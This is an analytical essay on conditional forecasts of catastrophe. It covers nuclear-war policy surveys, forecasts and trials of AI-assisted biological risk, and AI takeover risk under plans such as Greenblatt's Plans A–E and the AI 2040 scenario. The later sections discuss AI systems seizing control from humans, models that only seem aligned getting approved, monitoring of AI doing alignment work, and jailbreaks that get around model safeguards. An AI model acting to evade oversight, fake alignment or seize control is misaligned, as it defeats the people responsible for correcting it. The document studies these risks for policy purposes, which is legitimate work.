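The communications network would add to the hotlines that already connect some pairs of rivals. It would withstand cyberattacks and physical damage, and several leaders could use it at once. Supporters often cited the Cuban Missile Crisis as a case where good communication mattered. Doubters replied that some states have not answered calls on existing hotlines, that a government could use the network to spread confusion, and that better communication does not remove the causes of a conflict.

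A failsafe review would cover false alarms, technical faults and human error, and would focus on what each government could fix by itself. Critics said accidents make up little of the total risk, and the study's figures partly support them. If a mistaken launch by 2030 has a 1.3% chance and triples the risk, futures with such a launch account for only about 4% of the median expert's total risk (1.3% × 3). Even if that share were four times as large over the whole period to 2045, preventing every mistaken launch would cut the risk by less than 20%. This calculation is rough because the medians may come from different people. The forecast makes more sense if reviews also make deliberate use less likely, and many participants expected them to improve decisions in a crisis.

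Ending the president's sole authority was the only one of the six policies that any expert or superforecaster expected to raise the risk of nuclear war. The 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters who expected this thought it would slow the American response or weaken deterrence.

### From funding to adoption to risk

A policy that would halve the risk is worth little to a funder if no government will adopt it. Williams and colleagues therefore asked how likely governments were to adopt each policy, given three years to decide. They asked again, assuming a nonprofit team received $500 million to get the policy adopted.

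| Median chance of adoption | Experts: without funding | Experts: with funding | Superforecasters: without funding | Superforecasters: with funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 15% | 25% | 10% | 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 15% | 30% | 7% | 10% |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 30% | 9% | 12% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 6.5% | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| End of sole authority | 10% | 20% | 4% | 5% |
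| Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty | 5% | 6.5% | 5% | 9% |

These answers make it possible to follow the money through to the risk. For the communications network, using the experts' medians:

1. Funding raises the chance of adoption from 15% to 25%, which is 10 percentage points.
2. Adoption cuts the risk of catastrophe by 25%.
3. The risk to begin with is 5%.

Reduction in risk = 10% × 25% × 5% = 0.125 percentage points

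On this estimate, $500 million buys a one in 800 chance of preventing a nuclear catastrophe.

Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate, because the median answers to three questions may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the risk at 1%, 5% and 20%, and expect the network to cut it by 50%, 25% and 0%, respectively. The median risk times the median cut is 5% × 25%, or 1.25 percentage points. But the experts' individual reductions are 0.5, 1.25 and 0 points, so the median reduction is 0.5 points.

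In the survey, the experts' median estimate was that the network would reduce the risk by 0.85 points, not 1.25. The median expert thought funding would multiply the chance of adoption by 1.4, which would raise it from 15% to 21% rather than 25%. Funding would then reduce the risk by 6% × 0.85, or about 0.05 points, less than half the original estimate.

The average may be a better guide than the median for a funder who gives every expert equal weight, and it supports the opposite conclusion. A quarter of the experts expected the network to reduce the risk by at least 4.4 points, and none expected an increase. Combined with the median and the lower quartile, these figures imply an average reduction of at least 1.3 points. A few very worried experts therefore account for much of the network's estimated value.

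The chain also assumes that the network would work equally well however it came about, but a government that joined under pressure from a campaign might ignore the calls. Participants judged the effect as if work on the policy started immediately, while the adoption forecasts allowed three more years. A delay would leave the network less time to prevent a war before 2045.

Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to calculate a cost per life saved. Multiplying 0.125 percentage points by 10 million deaths gives 12,500 lives saved in expectation, at $40,000 each. But a nuclear war could kill many more than 10 million people, and much of the value of preventing one may lie in those worst cases, which the survey did not separate out.

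### What agreement on relative effects is worth

The experts' headline probability is five times the superforecasters', but the two groups' estimates of what the policies would do are much closer. The cut experts expect from the communications network is 1.7 times the cut superforecasters expect, and their expected cut from all six policies together is 1.2 times as large. Both groups also put the policies in nearly the same order. When participants ranked nine policies for funding (the six above and three specific to a region), 70% of experts and 77% of superforecasters put the network in their top three.

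A government can therefore decide which policy to try first without settling whether the risk is 5% or 1%, but it can't use the agreement to decide how much to spend. With the superforecasters' medians, the funding chain gives 8% × 15% × 1%, or 0.012 percentage points, about a tenth of the experts' figure. The headline forecasts differ fivefold, and a modest disagreement about the policy's effect and chance of adoption doubles that gap.

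Some of the closeness comes from the scale, because two people who expect a policy to help can only forecast a cut in risk between 0% and 100%, whereas their overall probabilities can differ a thousandfold. The medians are also closer together than the individual forecasts. For the network, the middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from a 10% cut to a 51% cut.

The larger difficulty is that nobody will observe the network's effect. Suppose governments build it and no catastrophe happens by 2045. By the experts' median forecasts, the chance of that outcome was 96.25% if the network works as forecast and 95% if it does nothing. These probabilities are so close that we could learn almost nothing from the outcome about whether the network worked.

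Williams and colleagues tried to avoid waiting for real outcomes by using reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what other participants will say. They asked everyone to guess the median expert's forecast of catastrophe and of several events. Earlier research suggests that forecasts made under this incentive can be as accurate as forecasts scored against real outcomes. But participants who guessed well did not hold noticeably different views about how effective the policies would be, so the scores give no reason to prefer one estimate over another. The survey also had questions due in 2026, such as the number of nuclear warheads and deaths in the war in Ukraine. Good answers to those would show that someone follows nuclear affairs closely, but not that they can judge how much a hotline would reduce the risk of nuclear war.

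The participants' agreement is weaker evidence because many of them had similar backgrounds and so may not have reached their views independently. Most lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few had experience in Russia, China or the Koreas, whose leaders would have to answer calls in a crisis. Experts with more years in the field expected the policies to help less, although their headline forecasts were no different. Williams and colleagues concede that their list of policies leaned towards restraint, whereas some experts believe that stronger arsenals would make war less likely.

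An older paper, *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that for many proposed measures, including smaller arsenals, we often don't know whether the net effect is good or bad. No participant expected harm from five of the six policies, but given that uncertainty, their agreement is as likely to reflect a shared assumption as shared knowledge. The communications network is more likely than most of the policies to be harmless, since leaders could decline to use it.

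### Escalation forecasts at the Carnegie Endowment

A pilot study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found much wider disagreement about the level of risk, and again some agreement about where to reduce it. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three one-day workshops held in 2024 with 36 people, including skilled forecasters, nuclear experts and country specialists. Participants in each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and one adversary (North Korea, Russia or China), all of which began with 25 deaths.

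Participants estimated the chance of a crisis escalating from each stage to the next. The stages were the opening crisis, 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear strike on an American state. Participants could also add transitions that skipped stages.

For one crisis with China, participants' estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis broke out once a second, the average wait for such a war would be eleven seconds by one participant's estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

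Part of this gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. Giving each step a 10% chance instead of 1% changes the result from one in 10 billion to one in 100,000, so a tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. But the Carnegie Endowment attributes most of the uncertainty to real ignorance about how escalation works. For each crisis, participants named between five and eight different routes as the most likely path to all-out war.

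The workshops then compared the steps by how much the chance of all-out war would fall if the chance of one step fell by 1%. With the other steps held fixed, the percentage fall equals the share of the chance of all-out war that comes from paths through that step. Two people can therefore give a step the same score even if one puts the chance of all-out war at one in a thousand and the other at one in a billion. The rankings were fairly consistent across the three workshops. On average, the most valuable steps to block were the top two, followed by the step from a nuclear alert to nuclear use in the region.

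The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that this consistency is partly built in, because most routes to the top pass through the upper rungs and those rungs will therefore usually score well. The ranking was also hard to act on. In two of the workshops, the organisers told participants which step scored highest on the participants' own numbers and asked for a practical way to make it less likely. Participants often struggled to name one, and they would probably have made most of their proposals anyway.

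Nuclear alerts were a more practical target. The estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45% chance it would do so before another 100 people had died. Alerts have happened before, so analysts understand them better than anything higher on the ladder, and the study recommends more work on preventing early ones.

Participants in all three workshops also recommended hotlines and other means of communicating in a crisis, with the same reservations as in the survey. This only weakly confirms the survey's finding that these were the most favoured policy, because some people were involved in both studies. Carnegie's list of participants includes Graham Stacey and Tong Zhao, whom Williams and colleagues interviewed when designing their questions, and Andreas Persbo, who co-wrote the survey.

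The Carnegie Endowment concludes that leaders cannot rely on forecasting to learn how different courses of action would change the chance of escalation. This directly challenges policy forecasts, although the two studies addressed different questions. A president in a crisis needs to know how one action would affect one adversary within days, whereas the survey's respondents estimated an average effect across all nuclear rivalries over two decades. Their answers were less scattered, but that doesn't make them more accurate.

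Carnegie suggests that intelligence agencies give leaders the range of individual estimates along with the agreed one. Presenting the survey's figures this way would improve them too. For the communications network, a minister would then hear that the estimated cut in risk is 25%, with half of the experts between 10% and 51%.

### After the survey

There is no public sign that a government has used the survey to choose a policy, though the organisers did try to reach officials. In October 2024, PAX sapiens, the Open Nuclear Network's parent organisation, announced a presentation alongside a meeting of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee (press release, *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). In July 2025, speakers at a webinar on the work said that forecasting still met resistance in nuclear policy (Open Nuclear Network, *ONN Webinar Recap*, 2025). Officials have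 sometimes responded to conditional forecasts from their own agencies. They apparently did so in 2022, when American intelligence reportedly gave a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson.

Alexander Sorg presented a later article version of the study at Harvard in October 2025. Its abstract, in the Managing the Atom Project's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), keeps the two headline medians and again ranks the communications network first. It also highlights two widely discussed ideas that participants considered less important: a promise never to use nuclear weapons first and an end to the president's sole authority.

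The survey used CATALINK, a design from the Institute for Security and Technology, as its example of such a network. The institute still listed CATALINK among its projects when it published Cortino's *IST at STRATCOM* in September 2026.

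## Forecasting AI-enabled epidemics with and without safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming each of 13 hypothetical capabilities of AI, including large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, and assuming both a dangerous capability and safeguards against it. Forecasts of what a crisis hotline would do can't be checked until governments build one, but these forecasts can be checked earlier because one of the assumed events happened within months of the survey.

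| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same influenza capability, but with safeguards | 0.4% | 1.3 |

The generalists' answers on AI capabilities were similar.

The virology test is a good indicator because researchers can repeat it on each new model. It consists of hard questions about why an experiment has gone wrong. Virologists working within their own specialties averaged 22.1%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. The July study's condition was harder to meet, since an AI system had to match the best of five teams of virologists. The influenza assumption is about what ordinary people could do with AI, which is closer to the danger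 but much harder to observe.

The forecast with safeguards assumes a policy with two parts. First, AI companies would have to keep the weights of their leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaking. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and remove its protections. Jailbreaking means using prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Second, major economies would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and check orders for anything suspicious.

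With both parts of the safeguards in place, the median expert's estimate fell by about two-thirds, from 1.25% to 0.4%. The influenza capability had added 0.95 percentage points to the baseline, and the safeguards removed 0.85 of them. In a milder scenario, where AI helped only 10% of non-experts, the safeguards again brought the estimate close to the baseline.

### An indicator that arrived early

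Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. AI had probably also gained a second capability on the list, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, but in this case the experts had already said how the virology result would change their estimate of the risk.

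According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers ran the test on current models because the experts had given it so much weight. So the forecasts had an immediate practical use: they helped the researchers decide what to measure.

The question assumed that AI would reach the virology threshold in the first quarter of 2026. A forecaster who gave a baseline risk of 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI reached the threshold, could not consistently have thought that result more than 20% likely, because 20% × 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once o3 had reached the threshold, that forecaster's estimate should have risen to about 1.5%. It could have risen further, because o3 reached it a year earlier than the question assumed, leaving more time before 2028 for better models to follow.

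The best available check is a later survey of a different group, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The institute began this work after a request in August 2025, so they answered at least four months after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median estimate of the risk in 2028 was 0.3%, and about three-quarters gave 1% or less.

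The estimate was therefore still at the old baseline of 0.3%, far below 1.5%. But the comparison is limited because the July study's figures are medians for experts alone, whereas the follow-up's median covers all 77 people, nearly two-fifths of them superforecasters. We don't know what this group would have estimated before o3. If its median would have been 0.06%, for example, then 0.3% was a fivefold rise.

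The follow-up also defined the event more broadly. It counted outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion in damage, even with fewer deaths, and explicitly included accidental releases. A broader definition can only make the event more likely, so it cannot explain why the estimate was so far below 1.5%.

The follow-up group may have expected safeguards to be in place by 2028. The July study's experts gave 0.4% for a future with safeguards, which is close to 0.3%. But the follow-up group would have needed a lot of confidence in governments to expect this, because the 0.4% depends on closed models and compulsory screening. Some respondents may not have known about o3's result, or may have decided that a written test is weak evidence of what people can do in a laboratory. Even if they doubted the test, their forecasts for a randomised trial show that they expected AI to help novices a great deal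 with practical work.

### A trial with 153 novices

The request in August 2025 had come from Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. It was running a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, and wanted forecasts of the outcome. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 novices to use the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters.

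The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but four people succeeded with AI and five without it. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, and the biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between theirs and the superforecasters'. However, the groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

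A difference of one person is also weak evidence that AI had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Pooling results from all five tasks in the trial gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group got further on nearly every intermediate step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that AI probably had no large effect in mid-2025, but possibly had a modest one. A biosecurity official could reasonably take some comfort from that, but only about beginners using models from that period.

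The novices could use o3, which had matched the top virologists, the event that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. Yet access to o3 and competing models produced no large improvement in the laboratory. An expert who learned both facts would have had good reason to forecast a risk well below 1.5%.

That cannot explain the 0.3%, though, because the 77 forecasters gave that estimate before they knew the trial's results. They then expected AI to be much more useful than it was.

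### What the forecasters did with the result

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

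The fall is too small to be strong evidence. According to a footnote by Parry and colleagues, the starting median is 0.3% or 0.2%, depending on whether one counts only the 65 people who answered twice or all 77. The individual changes are better evidence, since 26 of the 35 people who changed their answers moved in the direction that AI's disappointing result would suggest.

Parry and colleagues also asked what forecasters would think if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models.

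| Hypothetical success rate with AI | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

These answers imply that a drop from 25% success to 5% would cut the forecasters' estimate by about half. The actual result was 5.2%, where the median forecaster had expected 27%, and the median estimate fell by about a third. So the forecasters moved in the right direction, though perhaps not as far as their own answers implied. The comparison is rough because the hypothetical questions concerned future models and the medians may come from different people.

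The last row also allows a comparison with the July study, whose experts gave 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza. The follow-up group gave 1.3% if half of the novices completed the core tasks. Making influenza is harder than completing those tasks, but two largely different panels still put roughly the same risk on a world where AI has made many beginners competent. They seem to agree about what such a world would be like, and to be much less sure which test results would show that AI had made beginners that capable.

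The 30 people who didn't change their estimates may have had good reason. A trial with novices provides little evidence about the risk from a trained scientist with bad intentions, a state weapons programme or a laboratory accident, so someone who thinks most of the risk comes from those sources should hardly change their estimate. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, but that the trial directly tested only one way in which AI could contribute to an attack.

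Forecasts of the outbreak risk also varied much less in the second survey. Respondents had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's results, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the evidence rather than from people moving towards the group.

In a proper test, researchers would ask each of the 68 people from the July study for a new estimate for 2028 and compare it with that person's own conditional forecast. They would also need to ask which safeguards each person now expects, since someone who still gives 0.3% might be ignoring o3 or counting on new laws.

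### Newer models

After seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a very narrow range given that the group's median had just missed by more than 20 percentage points. The forecasters appear to have started from the 2025 result and added a little for progress.

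There is now some reason to think they added too little. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models. The models had often given wrong advice, even on work that needed only a computer, so poor laboratory technique was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 avoid several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find a larger benefit, though better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work.

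The analysis also weakens the common reassurance that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people get only from practice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that security planners rely too heavily on a would-be attacker's lack of experience. Like Rodriguez and colleagues, they published through SecureBio, which helped to test o3. The trial's low success rates show that inexperience kept most people from succeeding within eight weeks, but not how long it would hold them back if they had a better adviser.

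AI already clearly helps novices with biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on 57 novices, most of whom had some scientific and programming background. According to the summary in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Most participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted, despite the models' safeguards.

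Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial with a newer model. Reflection, an AI developer, gave novices five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either an unreleased version of its Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model. Nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gives a novice material help, and used the result as one input in judging how much risk releasing Beam would add.

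That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Reflection itself points to the small number of participants and one extreme result, both of which make a real effect harder to detect. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 also gives better evidence about their relative risk than about whether either is safe. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and Active Site plans to repeat its own. These trials may answer the hypothetical questions.

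Newer forecasts use different definitions, so they can't show whether the 2028 estimate should have risen. In late 2025, the crowd forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030. Spread evenly over about four years, that is nearly 2% a year, several times the follow-up group's estimate. But the question also covers epidemics among animals and plants, which could account for much of the difference.

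The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) produces weekly forecasts by AI models, including forecasts of human-caused epidemics. Its threshold is harm equivalent to 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and the financial figure is much lower than the follow-up's $1 trillion. The institute has also published preliminary AI forecasts that assume particular policies. Alexander points out that we don't yet know whether AI can make good conditional forecasts.

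### Requiring safeguards or trusting them

The forecast drop in risk from 1.25% to 0.4% with safeguards can support a law requiring them. If AI could teach half of all non-experts to make influenza, safeguards that cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives in expectation in 2028 alone (0.85% × 100,000). The expected number of lives saved would be higher because the forecast counts only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, and a bad one could kill millions.

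The benefit could also be larger than 0.85 points. Suppose the experts' forecast of 1.25% already included a one in four chance that governments and companies would adopt both safeguards. The risk if they did not adopt both would then be about 1.5%, since ¼ × 0.4% + ¾ × 1.53% = 1.25%.

A company that wants to release a powerful model can take the same forecast as a reason not to hold it back, since the risk with safeguards is almost back where it started. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* introduces this result with the words "more encouragingly". The company's reasoning is fair if the safeguards are really in place, because the remaining increase is 0.1 percentage points and a model that capable could also do a lot of good in medicine.

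However, the 0.4% forecast applies only if all frontier models stay closed and major economies make DNA screening compulsory, which no company can achieve alone. One developer could protect its own model perfectly while another published the weights of a similar one. Nobody has adopted this policy, so a company that has done only its own share can't accurately cite 0.4% as the current risk.

Events in 2026 suggest that the assumption does not yet hold. In September, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research. The physician Céline Gounder, in *Anthropic report* (2026), points out that the company blocked this work although no law required it to, and that DNA screening still has gaps. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, likewise argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough, and calls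 for clear triggers for action before a crisis.

Safeguards can also fail after they are adopted. If the experts assumed that the safeguards would work, but there is an even chance that they won't, the risk becomes ½ × 0.4% + ½ × 1.25%, or about 0.8%, nearly three times the baseline. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the novices got what they wanted from protected models, although their tasks fell far short of making a weapon. A minister should therefore ask for one forecast that assumes the safeguards work and another that assumes only that a law requiring them has passed, which allows for evasion and weak enforcement.

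How far a company can rely on the forecast depends partly on whether it can undo the release. METR's post argues that if a trial finds a problem with a closed model, the developer can tighten its safeguards, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. Nobody can recall published weights. Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because safeguards take months to build and a model may be ready before they are. Some companies' safety rules already depend on judgements of this kind. The 0.4% forecast could justify releasing a closed model and keeping the release under review, but it does not support releasing open weights, because it assumes that companies keep weights private.

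## AI takeover risk under different plans for AI development

The biology experts forecast how two safeguards would affect one kind of misuse. AI safety researchers have also estimated the risk under whole strategies for building advanced AI, from a deal between superpowers to no serious effort at safety. The risk they estimate is usually that of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans.

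### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans in order of the political will each requires.

| Plan | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Slow AI development down over about ten years and invest heavily in safety |
| B | The US government | Secures one to three years for focused safety work |
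| C | The leading AI company | Spends its lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands the work over to AI systems quickly and perhaps shakily |
| D | A small team inside a company | Uses limited computing power to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Makes almost no dedicated effort |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. The overall risk is an average weighted by how likely each plan is, so someone who agreed with Greenblatt on every technical question could still report 15% or 65%, depending on how they expected governments and companies to behave.

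Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in forecasting AI progress in 2025, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. That record is a reason to take Greenblatt's views on the pace of AI seriously, but it is little evidence of skill at forecasting takeover risk, because no contest has scored such forecasts.

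### Why the safest plan may not be the best target

Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Someone who saw only the 7% and 75% risk estimates would probably decide to work on Plan A instead.

The reason is that research aimed at a particular future helps only if that future comes about. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario described below that Greenblatt wrote with five others, puts the chance of something like its Plan A at between 5% and 20%. Even at 20%, futures with Plan A would contribute only 20% × 7%, or 1.4 percentage points, to the overall risk of takeover, so research that made Plan A perfectly safe could not reduce the overall risk by more than that.

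A modest improvement to a less safe but likelier plan can reduce the overall risk of AI takeover more than removing all the risk from a safer but less likely one. If Plan D had a 40% chance of being followed and a 50% risk of takeover (both figures are invented), research that cut the takeover risk to 45% would lower the overall risk by 2 percentage points.

The result is different for a campaigner, who can change which plan is followed. With the same invented figures, shifting five points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 5% × (50% − 7%), or about 2.2 points. So a diplomat with a real chance of causing that shift should work on the treaty, while an engineer at an AI company should probably work on Plan D. Greenblatt's recommendation depends on how much people can change each of these numbers, which is harder to estimate than the risks.

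High risk alone doesn't make a plan a good target for safety research. Plan E is the most dangerous of the five, but hardly anyone would use the research under it. Greenblatt advises building political will in that case.

People who favour Plan A also prepare for weaker plans. In a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors says that part of the team's alignment roadmap assumes Plan C, which leaves much less time. A METR staff member, writing in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls the full version "a very tall order" and describes METR's job as building the inspections for a "Plan A- or B+".

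### AI 2040: a deal between the United States and China

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments make their deal in 2029. They take control of the supply of new AI chips and trace an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, which they move to data centres that both sides can inspect. They ban rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems carry out the research that produces their successors. Developers must publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. This openness lets companies in several countries reach similar levels of AI capability, which makes it harder for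 one company or president to control all the powerful AI.

The deal also has to discourage both countries from leaving it. If it broke down, they would have far more computing power than when they signed, so a new race would be faster than before. The deal therefore lets each side destroy the computing power that the other has built since signing. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or these might be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

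In the mid-2030s, the governments pause AI development when systems are about as good as the best human experts. They put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, while other AI systems and people monitor them closely. They build more capable AI only when they judge alignment solved, and they can keep waiting if it isn't solved by 2040.

The project also sketches an outright shutdown, called Plan S, and Kokotajlo has some sympathy for it. His main objection is that the agreement wouldn't last. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, gives two examples in *Introducing Plan A*. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. Another problem is that inspectors would miss 1.5% of chips. The team calculates that a secret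 project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, so the open projects have to finish their safety work before then. Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that governments could sustain a deal for decades.

The scenario has its own Plans B, C and D, which differ somewhat from Greenblatt's. Its Plan B includes sabotage of Chinese AI projects. Its Plan D is a race at full speed, whereas Greenblatt's Plan D still has a small team working on safety. Forecasters therefore need to specify whose Plan D a risk estimate refers to.

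### What the 15% covers

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the world carries out Plan A. He says his co-authors' answers differ.

Kokotajlo's best-known figure is much higher. Earlier that month, the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* released an interview whose title included a 70% chance of AI going "horribly wrong". Hamamoto points out on the blog of the company TIMEWELL that Kokotajlo meant a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, but many people took the figure for the probability of human extinction.

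If the 15% and the 70% refer to roughly the same outcome, Plan A has a relative risk of about 0.2. They also imply a figure for the futures without it:

- If Plan A has a 5% chance, the risk without it is (70% − 5% × 15%) / 95%, or about 73%.
- If Plan A has a 20% chance, the risk without it is (70% − 20% × 15%) / 80%, or about 84%.

The more hope one has for Plan A, the worse the alternatives must be to keep the headline at 70%.

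The 15% is harder to reconcile with the team's estimate of how often a deal would fail. A comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the team's modelling gives about a 10% chance that a covert project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and roughly a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or degrades badly by then. If half of all deals fail and the total risk is 15%, the risk after a failed deal can't be above 30%, even if every deal that holds is perfectly safe. But Kokotajlo expects a breakdown to restart the race, and claims only that the world would be no worse off than without a deal, and perhaps somewhat better. If the risk after a breakdown returned to 70%, the total risk under Plan A would be at least 35%.

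Several things could explain the discrepancy. The 15% may assume that governments carry out the plan well and stick to it. A deal could also fail after researchers had solved most of the problem, or weaken without a full return to racing. Or the two figures may reflect different people's views. A president considering the deal would want to know which explanation is right, because cutting the risk from 70% to 15% is much better than cutting it to 35%.

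The condition is also loosely defined. The authors' 5–20% estimate is for Plan A "or something like it", and small differences may matter a great deal. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of the scenario, complains that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which were included for realism. The team has run about ten role-playing games in which the players start with an informal agreement between the US and China to pursue something like Plan A. In one game, the players limited computing power but left out the research transparency. They made little progress on alignment, a new administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls that roughly two games went this way. If such a deal counts as "something like" Plan A, the risk estimate should include its failures.

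### A conditional forecast close to certainty

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a conditional forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares regard human extinction as close to certain if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's.

For someone who accepts this forecast, the overall probability of doom is almost the same as the probability that somebody builds superintelligence in this way. Two people who both put the risk of extinction at 50% could disagree about what to do. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is coming, and gives it an even chance of being safe, should fund alignment research. Someone who gives it an even chance of being built, and is sure that it would kill everyone, has little reason to support anything except preventing its construction.

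Because the condition covers "anyone", a company that holds back reduces the risk little if a rival goes ahead. The forecast therefore supports a worldwide halt much more than restraint by one developer or country.

The book's forecast is about superintelligence built with today's methods. Plan A aims to have developers spend a decade replacing those methods before anyone builds superintelligence, so the forecast doesn't strictly contradict Kokotajlo's 15%. The disagreement is about whether developers would succeed. According to Kokotajlo, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks officials would at some early stage approve AI systems that only seemed to be aligned. Kokotajlo also considers this the most likely way for Plan A to fail, so he and the institute differ mainly over how probable it is.

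A forecast that assumes present methods can also mislead people when it is quoted without that assumption. The post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* suggests separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk. A commenter objects that developers will have different techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the first number could be far too high as a forecast of what will happen, and people would still quote it as one.

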